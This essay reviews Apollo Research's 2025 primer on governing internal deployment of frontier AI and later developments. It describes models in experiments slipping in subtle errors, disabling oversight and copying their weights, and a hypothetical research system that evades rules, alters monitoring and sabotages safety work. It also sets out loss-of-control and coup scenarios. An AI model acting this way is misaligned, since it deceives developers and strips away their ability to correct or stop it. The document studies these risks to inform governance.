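# Apollo Research's 2025 recommendations for governing the internal deployment of frontier AI

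## What did Apollo Research propose in April 2025, and to whom?

On 17 April 2025, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on governing internal deployment. Internal deployment means making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. A developer's staff can use a new model before its release to customers or the public, but policymakers and companies have mostly concentrated on the release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the earlier period needs rules too, and made five recommendations to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

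Suppose a company finishes training a coding agent in January and plans to sell it in June. In February, its engineers connect the agent to the company's code. The agent reads files, writes changes, runs tests and, if it has permission, merges the result without waiting for a person. It is now changing the company's software, perhaps including the software that will train the next model, before any customer has used it or any public document has described it.

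Stix and colleagues count the model, its prompts and its connected databases as parts of a "system". So a model already on sale can presumably still be deployed internally in a second form, with permissions or instructions that no customer gets.

### Apollo Research and the authors

Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, above all deception. In May 2024, on its first anniversary, Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation focusing on "deceptively aligned" AI systems, roughly those that appear to share their developers' aims but do not. It says it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. It began as a non-profit project under a fiscal sponsor. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and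 setting up a team to build safety products.

The primer has nine authors: Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo, Girish Sastry, Marius Hobbhahn, Alejandro Ortega, Mikita Balesni, Annika Hallensleben, Nix Goldowsky-Dill and Lee Sharkey. Sastry is the only one listed as independent of Apollo, which Hobbhahn founded and runs.

Apollo has a commercial interest in this subject, because the primer recommends that outside specialists help test internal models for deception, and Apollo sells that service. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the organisation generally asks the parties it works for to pay market rates, but refuses fees that depend on the outcome and grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Its commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the proposal, since people who know how to run such tests are likely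 to be paid for running them. Apollo later got work of this kind. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, with internal deployment as part of their brief.

### Four terms

A safety framework, which Stix and colleagues call a "Frontier Safety Policy", is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, a company might promise to tighten security if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A tripwire is a test result or capability level like this one, set in advance, that obliges the company to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks by April 2025.

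A system card describes a particular system's capabilities, test results and safeguards. Developers usually publish it on the day of release or shortly afterwards. In an early example, at the back of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had engaged more than 50 experts to help it understand the model's risks. It also reported that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, based on a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center.

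Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge so that its developer leaves it unrestricted. Unlike skill at hacking, skill at scheming can make tests for everything else unreliable. In controlled experiments that Apollo ran in 2024, frontier models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight mechanisms, and tried to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server. Stix and colleagues describe the scheming that researchers had seen up to then as incompetent.

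Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train or improve other AI systems. In early 2025 the evidence for it was mostly about code, such as Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in September 2026, up from under 1% in February.

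### How the primer builds to its recommendations

Stix and colleagues began by arguing that a developer might gain more from using a model that can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, than from selling it. Releasing the model would also let competitors examine it. They therefore expected that some future systems would only ever be used inside the companies that built them. They also thought there was little time to make rules, since company leaders were forecasting human-level AI by about 2030.

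The second chapter describes how an internal system may differ from a released one in its safeguards, who can access it and what they use it for. It then presents two scenarios. The first is loss of control, in which a scheming system that is automating AI research gathers resources until people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. In the second, a company or a few people within it gain, unnoticed, enough capability to threaten an elected government.

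Apollo Research reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could often be read to include a developer's own use. It also looked at how American regulators treat dangerous products before anyone sells them. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess ebolavirus. A chemical manufacturer that wants to try a new substance on a test market must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose. Makers of new pesticides need a permit before field testing, and must submit earlier toxicity results to get it.

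Several of the recommendations come directly from these cases. The proposed limits on who may use a model are based on limits on who may handle a chemical, and the proposed disaster plans for AI are based on the incident response plans that laboratories must file. But the analogy supports more government control than Apollo Research proposes. In most of these examples a government agency decides whether the activity may begin, while the primer would leave that decision, at least at first, to a body that the company itself sets up.

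The five recommendations are these:

1. Safety frameworks: extend them explicitly to internal models, with tests for scheming before internal use and safeguards that follow from the results.
2. Internal usage policies: write down which staff, and which AI systems, may use an internal model, for what, and under what conditions.
3. Oversight frameworks: set out who decides on internal deployment and how the company enforces the other two documents.
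4. Targeted transparency: give safety information to chosen recipients, namely staff with access and relevant government agencies, and not to everyone.
5. Disaster resilience plans: agree emergency procedures with governments for threats that get past everything else.

The third recommendation includes creating two new bodies. An Internal Deployment Team, drawn from technical and governance staff, would test a new system, apply safeguards and write up the results, including a system card. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, preferably made up of outside experts, would read the write-up and decide whether anyone in the company may use the system. If the board approved, it would write the usage policy before the team switched on access. Afterwards, the board would pass information to staff and government while the team continued testing.

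Stix and colleagues compare the layers of their proposal to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but they hope the holes do not line up. A company could adopt one layer without the rest, though Stix and colleagues expect all the layers together to give more protection.

### Limits the authors set

The proposals cover only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, so a small specialised tool would rarely fall under them, however widely a company used it. They also target only the two scenarios above. They do not cover spies stealing a model, a rogue employee using it for private ends, or an AI system giving a company's leaders misleading strategic advice, although Apollo Research considers these risks important and some of the safeguards would help against them.

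The recommendations are also addressed to companies, not legislators. Stix and colleagues say this reflects the narrow scope of their report, not a judgment about where intervention would work best in future. The scheme uses tripwires, so a company has to impose restrictions only when test results give it reason to. Governments would mainly receive information and trade with companies, offering things such as energy supplies or physical security for data centres. Stix and colleagues call their proposal a "first prototype" and say they aim to start a conversation among decision-makers in companies, governments and society.

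Apollo Research itself took the conversation about internal deployment to governments, making them an early second audience for the primer. Apollo's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists a follow-up memorandum on internal deployment under the EU's AI Act and an article in TIME written with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Apollo's staff also met members of the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute, officers from US intelligence agencies, and congressional staff.

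### What anyone outside knew in 2025

Apollo Research admits that it had little information to work from. Its best-known example is GPT-4, which it says was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023. That is a reasonable guess, but neither of the underlying OpenAI documents gives that figure for internal use. In the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI says that training ended in August 2022, about seven months before release, and that it had been testing and improving the model since then. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI mentions six months spent "iteratively aligning" the model. It also says there that staff had been using GPT-4 for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but doesn't say since when.

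Their second example is Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second sample. They say it was finished in late 2022 and publicly available in early 2024, which would mean more than a year of internal use only. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first developed the model in late 2022 and tested it internally, but by September 2023 was using it to provide preset voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners the riskier ability, copying a voice of the user's choosing, in March 2024, and had still not made it widely available that June. "Over a year" therefore fits only the voice copying.

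Stix and colleagues cite two other cases: a code-generating system that Meta used only in-house, for Instagram and Facebook, and an Anthropic employee's remark that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The four cases, two of them unclear, are enough to show that capable models sometimes spend months inside a company before release. They don't show what is typical or whether companies relaxed their safeguards in the meantime. Stix and colleagues concede that there was no public evidence either way about the safeguards.

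### METR's earlier argument

The closest precursor is METR's short January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR, like Apollo, evaluates frontier models, and it included its own past work and Apollo's among the efforts that had focused on testing before release.

METR argued that testing before sale works for ordinary products such as cars because the main person at risk is the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never become customers, and it can do so before it is released. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control, possibly even during training. All of this could happen before a developer runs its pre-release tests. METR still wanted those tests, but asked companies to look for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest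 before widespread internal use. It also asked them to monitor internal use, secure the weights, and publish their policies for managing the risks, with much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

METR's views largely overlap with the primer's but differ in two ways. METR listed theft first, while Stix and colleagues put it outside the primer's scope. METR also held that the public has a right to understand what is happening inside these companies. Stix and colleagues would give the public only a high-level outline, partly because they feared speeding up a race between developers.

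The web summary, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), called the primer "the first report of its kind". That was fair for the legal review and the detailed governance mechanisms, but the central idea was already in METR's essay. Apollo has since acknowledged this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which links to the essay as an earlier case against relying on tests of the finished model.

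### Was governance really absent?

In their summary, Stix and colleagues write that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", but in their conclusion they say outright that there is none. Their own footnotes contain evidence against this. Anthropic's safety framework already aimed to ensure safe use by the company's employees, and it treated autonomous AI research as a capability that could trigger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, which the company had revised two days before the primer came out, covered significant agents "deployed only internally". Twenty companies had also signed a commitment to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, including against insiders.

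It is more accurate to say that some developers had covered internal use in their frameworks, but outsiders could not see how they applied those passages, or which staff could use an unreleased model and for what. On this reading, the first recommendation is a smaller step than the word "absent" implies, since at least two of the companies it addresses had already begun to take it.

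## Why would AI used only inside its developer carry different risks from released AI?

Stix and colleagues argue that the most capable AI models may be less safe when only their developer's staff can use them than when anyone can rent them. Internal use has apparent safety advantages, since outsiders can't ask the model for help with a weapon and the people who built it are close at hand if it goes wrong. Their argument starts from three differences between internal and released systems, in safeguards, access and use.

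### Three differences

Before releasing a model, a company usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, adds filters and disables some abilities. It can use the model internally before doing any of this. It may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request, because researchers get more out of a model that never refuses. Someone measuring how much a model knows about growing a pathogen, for example, needs a version that will answer. Stix and colleagues expect safeguards to be weaker on internal models, partly because safeguards often make a model less capable. A company also has less reason to worry about customers and its reputation when only its own engineers use a model. Stix and colleagues also suspect that companies learn what a new system can do largely by using it, and so discover problems only after something has failed.

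Permissions may differ even more. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or alter its production systems, while an internal research system might do both. Stix and colleagues divide such permissions into reading the company's code, research and data; writing new code, including the code that trains later models; and executing that code or merging it without anyone's approval. In the extreme case, a system could change its own weights or training, or the mechanisms meant to oversee it. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what any company allowed, so they inferred the likely permissions from what a system would need to be useful. A system cannot train models without computing power or test ideas without running experiments, and a company that wants this work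 done will probably grant the access.

Customers use a model through an interface that the company meters and logs. Employees may be able to bypass that interface and, for instance, rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's input. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who tells a system always to act in that employee's own interest. They also cite a real case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok 3 model at one point had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Far fewer people probe an internal system than a public product like Grok 3.

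It is hard to say how many people should have access to an internal AI system. Giving it to the whole company, and perhaps contractors, means more people can misuse it, but limiting it to the chief executive and a few colleagues leaves hardly anyone able to notice if they misuse it. Stix and colleagues also count other AI systems as users, and think some internal systems may have no human users at all.

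The last difference is what the system is used for. An employee might ask it to tidy up an email or do part of a project, or a company might let it replace a whole team. Kwon and Casper mention uses outside AI research, such as studying users' emotional responses and social connections to keep them engaged with a product. The threats described in the primer come mostly from using the system for AI research, because that work shapes the next system.

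Having few, known users mostly reduces a risk of misuse that Stix and colleagues had already put outside their scope. Kwon and Casper write that companies accept weaker safeguards internally partly because they control the environment and the users are employees, not anonymous strangers. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent is much less likely to be among a few thousand employees than among the general public, so removing a refusal filter for staff is not in itself reckless. But a refusal filter protects against users, and in the primer's loss of control scenario the danger comes from the system itself. In the other scenario, it comes from people at the top of the company, who may also control the logs.

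### Why keep the best model inside?

The economic argument that a system able to do AI research may be worth more to a company in use than on sale depends on scale. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, at which point income from selling access would look small. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give this figure some support in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, with running costs like today's, one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

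Competition gives companies a second motive to keep models internal. A company has the most to lose from letting rivals examine its model if the first to reach human-level AI gains a lead that nobody can close. Stix and colleagues think companies in such a race may stop publishing research as well as selling products. Their clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which says it plans to have only one product, a safe superintelligence. Anything it builds before then would presumably stay inside the company.

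Companies need revenue. Selling models helps pay for the computing power that trains the next ones, and a company that withholds its best model gives its competitors a chance to take its customers. Stix and colleagues support the idea of a "winner takes all" market by citing the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by 96 experts, but the passage they quote is about sales. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train and only a few cents per query to run, so a leading company can serve many users cheaply and capture the market. That is a reason to release a model. A company would have reason to withhold it if a lead in research were worth more than a lead in customers. Stix and colleagues forecast that it will be, but they give no figures for the value of either.

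Apollo's argument depends little on whether companies release their best models. If they never did, secrecy would be a bigger problem, but a system can go wrong in a company's research department whether or not a version of it is also on sale. A company can sell its models and automate its research at the same time, as the leading ones were doing by 2026. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release because choices about how to use AI in research affect which products appear later, and when.

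### Loss of control

Stix and colleagues begin with misalignment, meaning that a system's goals differ from what its developers intended. This can happen because developers mistakenly reward the wrong thing, or because a system that behaves well in training behaves differently in new situations. They add the hypothesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Systems with very different goals may therefore all come to seek resources and avoid being shut down, even without malice. Such a system also does better if its developers don't notice, so Stix and colleagues regard scheming as a natural strategy for it.

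Apollo Research illustrates the risk with a hypothetical company that gives an AI system the mission of improving AI research. The system does well, for example by cutting the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and more freedom. Then it runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal questions, and people who argue about its objectives or try to change them. Getting around these obstacles and acquiring more resources both help with the mission. Each time the system evades a rule and the work goes faster, the success reinforces the behavior. Eventually it hides what it does, and it might plant copies of itself, alter the monitoring, and sabotage safety research that could expose it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

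This story leaves out a step, because a model's weights do not change merely because it completed a task. For the habit to take hold, the company would have to keep training the system, or train its successors, on the system's own work, and score the results without looking closely at how the system got them. A company in a hurry might well choose to do that, but someone could intervene at that point.

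The argument about human checking is more convincing. Stix and colleagues expect a company to replace its current system as soon as a new one is ready, which leaves less time to examine each system. Tests also become too easy as systems improve, and researchers may be unable to write harder ones quickly enough. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Apollo's latest report on the subject, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) add that human review can become a bottleneck. If a research cycle takes 100 hours, including 10 of human review, skipping the review saves a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. But if AI systems cut the other 90 hours to one, skipping the review shortens the cycle from 11 hours to one. So the temptation to drop human checks is strongest when AI systems are doing most of the work.

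### How fast is three times as fast?

To give a feel for the speeds involved, Stix and colleagues offer a short calculation about algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to train a system to a given level of performance. They take an existing estimate that it improves threefold a year. Developers can then match this year's result next year with a third of the computing power. If E₀ is the efficiency at the start, the efficiency after t years is

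E(t) = E₀ × 3^t

Suppose an internal AI system "triples" the rate of progress. Stix and colleagues change the yearly factor of progress from 3 to 9. To find how long the company takes to make what used to be a year's progress, they solve 9^t = 3, which gives t = 0.5, or six months.

But making a year's progress in six months means going twice as fast, not three times as fast. A company going three times as fast makes three ordinary years of progress in one. If each ordinary year brings a threefold improvement, that is a 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold improvement in a year. Solving 27^t = 3 gives t = 1/3, so the company would make an ordinary year's progress in four months.

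If the speed of progress triples, a year's progress takes four months, whether one counts in years, quarters or days. One could also read "triple" loosely as tripling the yearly growth factor, but the answer then depends on the period chosen. For example, threefold growth a year is the same as about 1.32-fold growth a quarter. Tripling the quarterly factor gives about 3.95-fold growth a quarter, or 243-fold a year, so a year's progress at the original rate would take about ten weeks. Chan and colleagues use "pace" to mean speed, writing that at ten times today's pace a year's progress would take about five weeks.

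The table shows both readings, with the growth in efficiency per year and the time that a former year's progress would take.

| Claimed speed-up | Multiplying the yearly factor | Multiplying the speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold, 12 months | 3-fold, 12 months |
| Three times | 9-fold, 6 months | 27-fold, 4 months |
| Ten times | 30-fold, nearly 4 months | 59,049-fold, about 5 weeks |

The choice of reading matters only a little for a tripling. A three-month safety review of each new system would use up half of the primer's six-month "year" and three quarters of a four-month one. The six-month figure makes the danger look smaller than the primer's own assumption implies, so correcting it strengthens the argument. The two readings differ greatly for a tenfold speed-up, and anyone planning an emergency response would want to know which one a company meant when it reported a figure.

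A bigger problem is that neither reading gives the runaway progress that the calculation is meant to illustrate. Both describe steady exponential growth, only faster than before. Progress would run away only if the speed-up itself kept growing as each system built a better one. Stix and colleagues say this could happen, but they don't calculate it. A company also usually has to train a new model to turn greater efficiency into greater capability, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more.

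### Would progress keep speeding up?

Chan and colleagues model the feedback for the case in which AI systems have taken over all AI research. The result depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI means more research labour, but new ideas also get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

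Something else may well get in the way, and the most serious candidate is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million brilliant AI researchers with nowhere to run their experiments might achieve little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this objection into something measurable. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

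dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a scaling constant, and F combines research computing power K with research labour L. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. How well labour can replace computing power within F matters most, and economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

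If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments, and explosive growth is possible if φ + λ is also above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if φ alone were above 1, but in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

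Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily staff and computing power can replace each other. They used changes in the mix of the two at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing got cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, which keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for that, they got −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

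Both estimates are weak evidence. They rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no real data on research computing power, so they applied the ratio of research to training spending from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong. More recent work has not settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model limits on training and experimental computing power.

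Nobody knows whether AI progress would turn into an intelligence explosion, but Pistillo and colleagues say the risk of losing control does not depend on one. Their argument improves on the primer in this respect. They describe three ways people could lose control at any speed of progress. Reviewers may see only what other AI systems have selected for them. They may also face so much output that they must either approve it without proper review or have more AI systems review it. And once AI systems choose which questions to study, people may no longer know what the work is for, let alone whether it is sound. A company with a modest, steady speed-up could have all these problems, though acceleration would make them worse by leaving less time to notice and respond.

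It does need a misaligned system.

### How good is the evidence of scheming?

When Stix and colleagues wrote, the evidence came from purpose-built experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects produced striking anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee who saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

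Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar habits in research on scheming: striking single examples, few control conditions, and language that credits models with intentions. In Apollo's 2024 experiments, some prompts told the model to pursue its goal "at all costs" and then showed it that its developers wanted something else. If the model goes on to disable an oversight mechanism, that shows it can do so, but not whether it would tend to without such prompting. The tendency matters more to a company deciding what to let the model do. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) criticizes artificial tests in much the same way and examines incidents in real use instead. Summerfield and colleagues still think the risk is serious enough to deserve better experiments, and they accept that there are good theoretical reasons to look for scheming.

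Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published a broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, in October 2026. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, assessing whether each study measured what it was designed to measure, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", a label that describes its quality and direction and is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception received the same label and had the broadest evidence of the eight properties. The two available studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps itself running, pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running.

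No study in the review gave strong evidence that its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous abilities, because they would have to give a system a real chance to escape or do harm. The studies also covered only models available up to mid-2025, which were well behind the best systems by the time the review appeared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

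Apollo's position has moved somewhat closer to that of its critics. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that studying how scheming might arise has replaced testing current models as the organisation's first priority, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It also says that researchers now have naturally occurring examples to study, including models that reason at length about how their developers are overseeing them.

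Given this evidence, the primer's prediction about scheming seems too strong. Stix and colleagues say that, without a breakthrough on misalignment, we should expect misalignment and scheming in some of the systems that companies use for AI research. But being unable to guarantee that a system is honest doesn't give us evidence of scheming. A good schemer would be hard to catch, so a clean test result offers only limited reassurance, but this doesn't make scheming more likely. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that the first recommendation depends on, which is that companies should look for scheming before giving a system wide permissions.

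### Concentration of power

The other threat exists even if the system does exactly what its users tell it to do. A company that sped up its research mostly through better software would not need to buy unusual amounts of hardware, which outsiders could notice, so it could build up an enormous lead without visible warning. Its AI workers would not tire, and it could run as many copies of them as its computing power allowed. Stix and colleagues observe that it could also train them not to strike. Such a company might outcompete firms with human staff in almost any industry, while regulators struggled to follow what it was doing.

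Apollo Research's primer describes two ways an AI company could come to threaten an elected government. In the gradual one, the government relies on the company's systems for more and more of its critical work, and power shifts to whoever controls them. The other is a coup. A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or talk, but a small group with a sufficiently capable AI system might not need them. In the primer's example, a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next system, perhaps with no sinister intent at first. Later they use it to write persuasive material, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan schemes that leave no paper trail. To take over, they might rely on military AI systems with hidden loyalties, hack automated weapons, secretly develop new weapons, or paralyse any response before resistance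 could organise.

For this to work, the system has to be better than top human experts at skills such as persuasion, military command and hacking. The most direct routes also require the armed forces to depend heavily on AI already. Chan and colleagues share the concern but list possible obstacles. Rivals may soon acquire the same capabilities, and new technologies still need physical experiments and supply chains, which AI may not speed up much.

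The coup scenario is also in some tension with the primer's argument about incentives, which describes a race in which competitors are close enough to worry about. A coup would require them to be far behind. Both can be true if a small lead quickly grows into a large one, but that depends on runaway progress. Limits on computing power could make the scenario less likely in two ways. If researchers need more and larger experiments to keep making progress, acceleration may stall, and a company that tried to continue would have to buy more hardware, which outsiders could see. The coup scenario therefore depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, although loss of control can happen without one.

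Still, others share Apollo's worry. Chan and colleagues warn of an erosion of checks on power and a loss of human oversight. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Girish Sastry, who co-wrote the primer.

### Secrecy, permissions and capability

Internal deployment involves several problems that need different remedies, though much of the primer treats it as a single condition. One way to separate them is to imagine that a company published everything it knew about its internal systems.

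Publishing information about internal AI use would address the risks that come from secrecy. As Kwon and Casper point out, a released model draws user complaints, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. An internal model draws none of these, so it can take governments by surprise, and the company feels less pressure to fix problems. An undetected build-up of power depends on secrecy, but misalignment has much less to do with it, so a company could publish daily reports on its AI systems' work and still lose control of one of them.

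In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggest concentrating on a system's permissions, because nobody agrees which capabilities, at what level, would make loss of control possible. They ask where and for what a company is using the system, which resources it can reach, and what it has authority to do with them. A military system that helps to choose targets carries different risks from one that transcribes old documents, even if the same model runs both. A system might also be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post there. They count AI research as a high-stakes setting, alongside the military and critical infrastructure.

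An AI used inside its developer can help train later models, so a mistake or hidden aim in it can carry over into those models and affect everyone who uses them. Wide permissions carry risks outside AI developers too. A bank that let a released model rewrite its payment software could cause a great deal of damage, but that model would not be helping to train the next one.

A system capable of designing a dangerous virus is a hazard wherever it is, but releasing it adds the risk that outsiders will misuse it. Keeping it inside the company reduces that risk, at least as long as nobody steals it. The primer's emphasis on secrecy tends to obscure this advantage of internal use. Release would not remove all the risks of internal use, however, because it would end much of the secrecy but leave the system's permissions inside the company unchanged.

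### How Apollo has refined the argument

The primer used "loss of control" for a process that could leave developers permanently unable to recover. In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues divide the term into three categories, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain, as when an AI agent deleted a database after its user had told it not to modify the code. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They plotted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature, of which eight were bounded and four strict. The distinction is useful because a deviation, or even a bounded event, is not evidence that strict loss of control is close.

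Apollo Research also allows for loss of control without misalignment, through an ordinary malfunction in a system that has too much access, so its argument depends less on scheming. It is less persuasive when it speculates that, once capable systems have such access, most paths eventually lead to loss of control. Almost any small yearly risk becomes likely over a long enough period, and the Playbook doesn't estimate how large the yearly risk would be.

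Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (June 2026) is more careful. It describes ways an AI system could cause loss of control while working on AI research, and it applies under three conditions: the developer uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and the system is misaligned and inclined to scheme. The leading companies say they already meet the first condition. The second is a matter of degree. The third is the one in dispute, and Apollo now treats it as an assumption, saying only that a developer could plausibly meet it without knowing.

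Apollo Research also does not assume that the system will carry out every step perfectly or escape detection. This matters for policy because monitoring and limits on access are much more useful against a system that makes mistakes. The scenario does not require runaway progress either. The central worry is now that a misaligned system passes its misalignment on to its successors, a process that Pistillo and colleagues have since named the "misalignment cycle".

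The map covers only pathways in which an AI system itself carries out the actions, so it leaves out a coup by an executive with an obedient system. Of the primer's two threats, Apollo has gone on to analyze only loss of control.

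## What has internal use at AI companies looked like since, and does it bear out the argument?

When Stix and colleagues made their predictions in April 2025, almost nobody outside the AI companies could see how those companies used their own models. By December 2026 outsiders knew a good deal more, mainly because Anthropic had let METR's staff work inside the company for eleven weeks and because AI agents at several companies had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

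### Do the best models stay inside?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which compares Anthropic's public models with the versions its staff used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half people worked on it full-time from August to October. METR, which took no payment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

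The comparison uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score, so that people can compare models that were tested on different ones. Anthropic adds its own benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's spring 2026 figures, points out.

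In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, used METR's chart to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. By Brinton's calculation, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points from late February to late September 2026, or 5.4 points allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

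Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored about 153, and its Mythos Preview, from two months later, scored about 161. The five-point gap is a little over half of that unusually large jump. Until late 2025, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15.5 points a year, so a five-point gain took nearly four months. Since then they have risen by nearly 29 points a year, so the same gain now takes about two months.

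Ordinary preparation for release would produce roughly the same two-month gap. A company that released every model two months after its staff got it would show the same five points. So the gap confirms that companies have their best models internally first, which few people doubted, but it isn't evidence that they hoard them.

The figure covers only one company, and it may also understate how long the models are in internal use. METR dated each internal version from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. A smaller team may have been using it for weeks by then, which already counts as internal deployment under the primer's definition.

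Stix and colleagues also expected companies to cut back on releases, but this had not happened as of autumn 2026. Dates in Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026) show that Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between 16 April and 22 September, about one every eight weeks. Opus is not Anthropic's strongest line, so a company could in principle keep up this pace while withholding a much better model. But Anthropic describes the September version in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) as matching the stronger Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable was also on sale. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and income and customers evidently still matter to both companies.

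At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The primer had expected companies to withhold models for a different reason, to protect a lead. But the effect on the gap could be the same if staff keep using models that the public can't.

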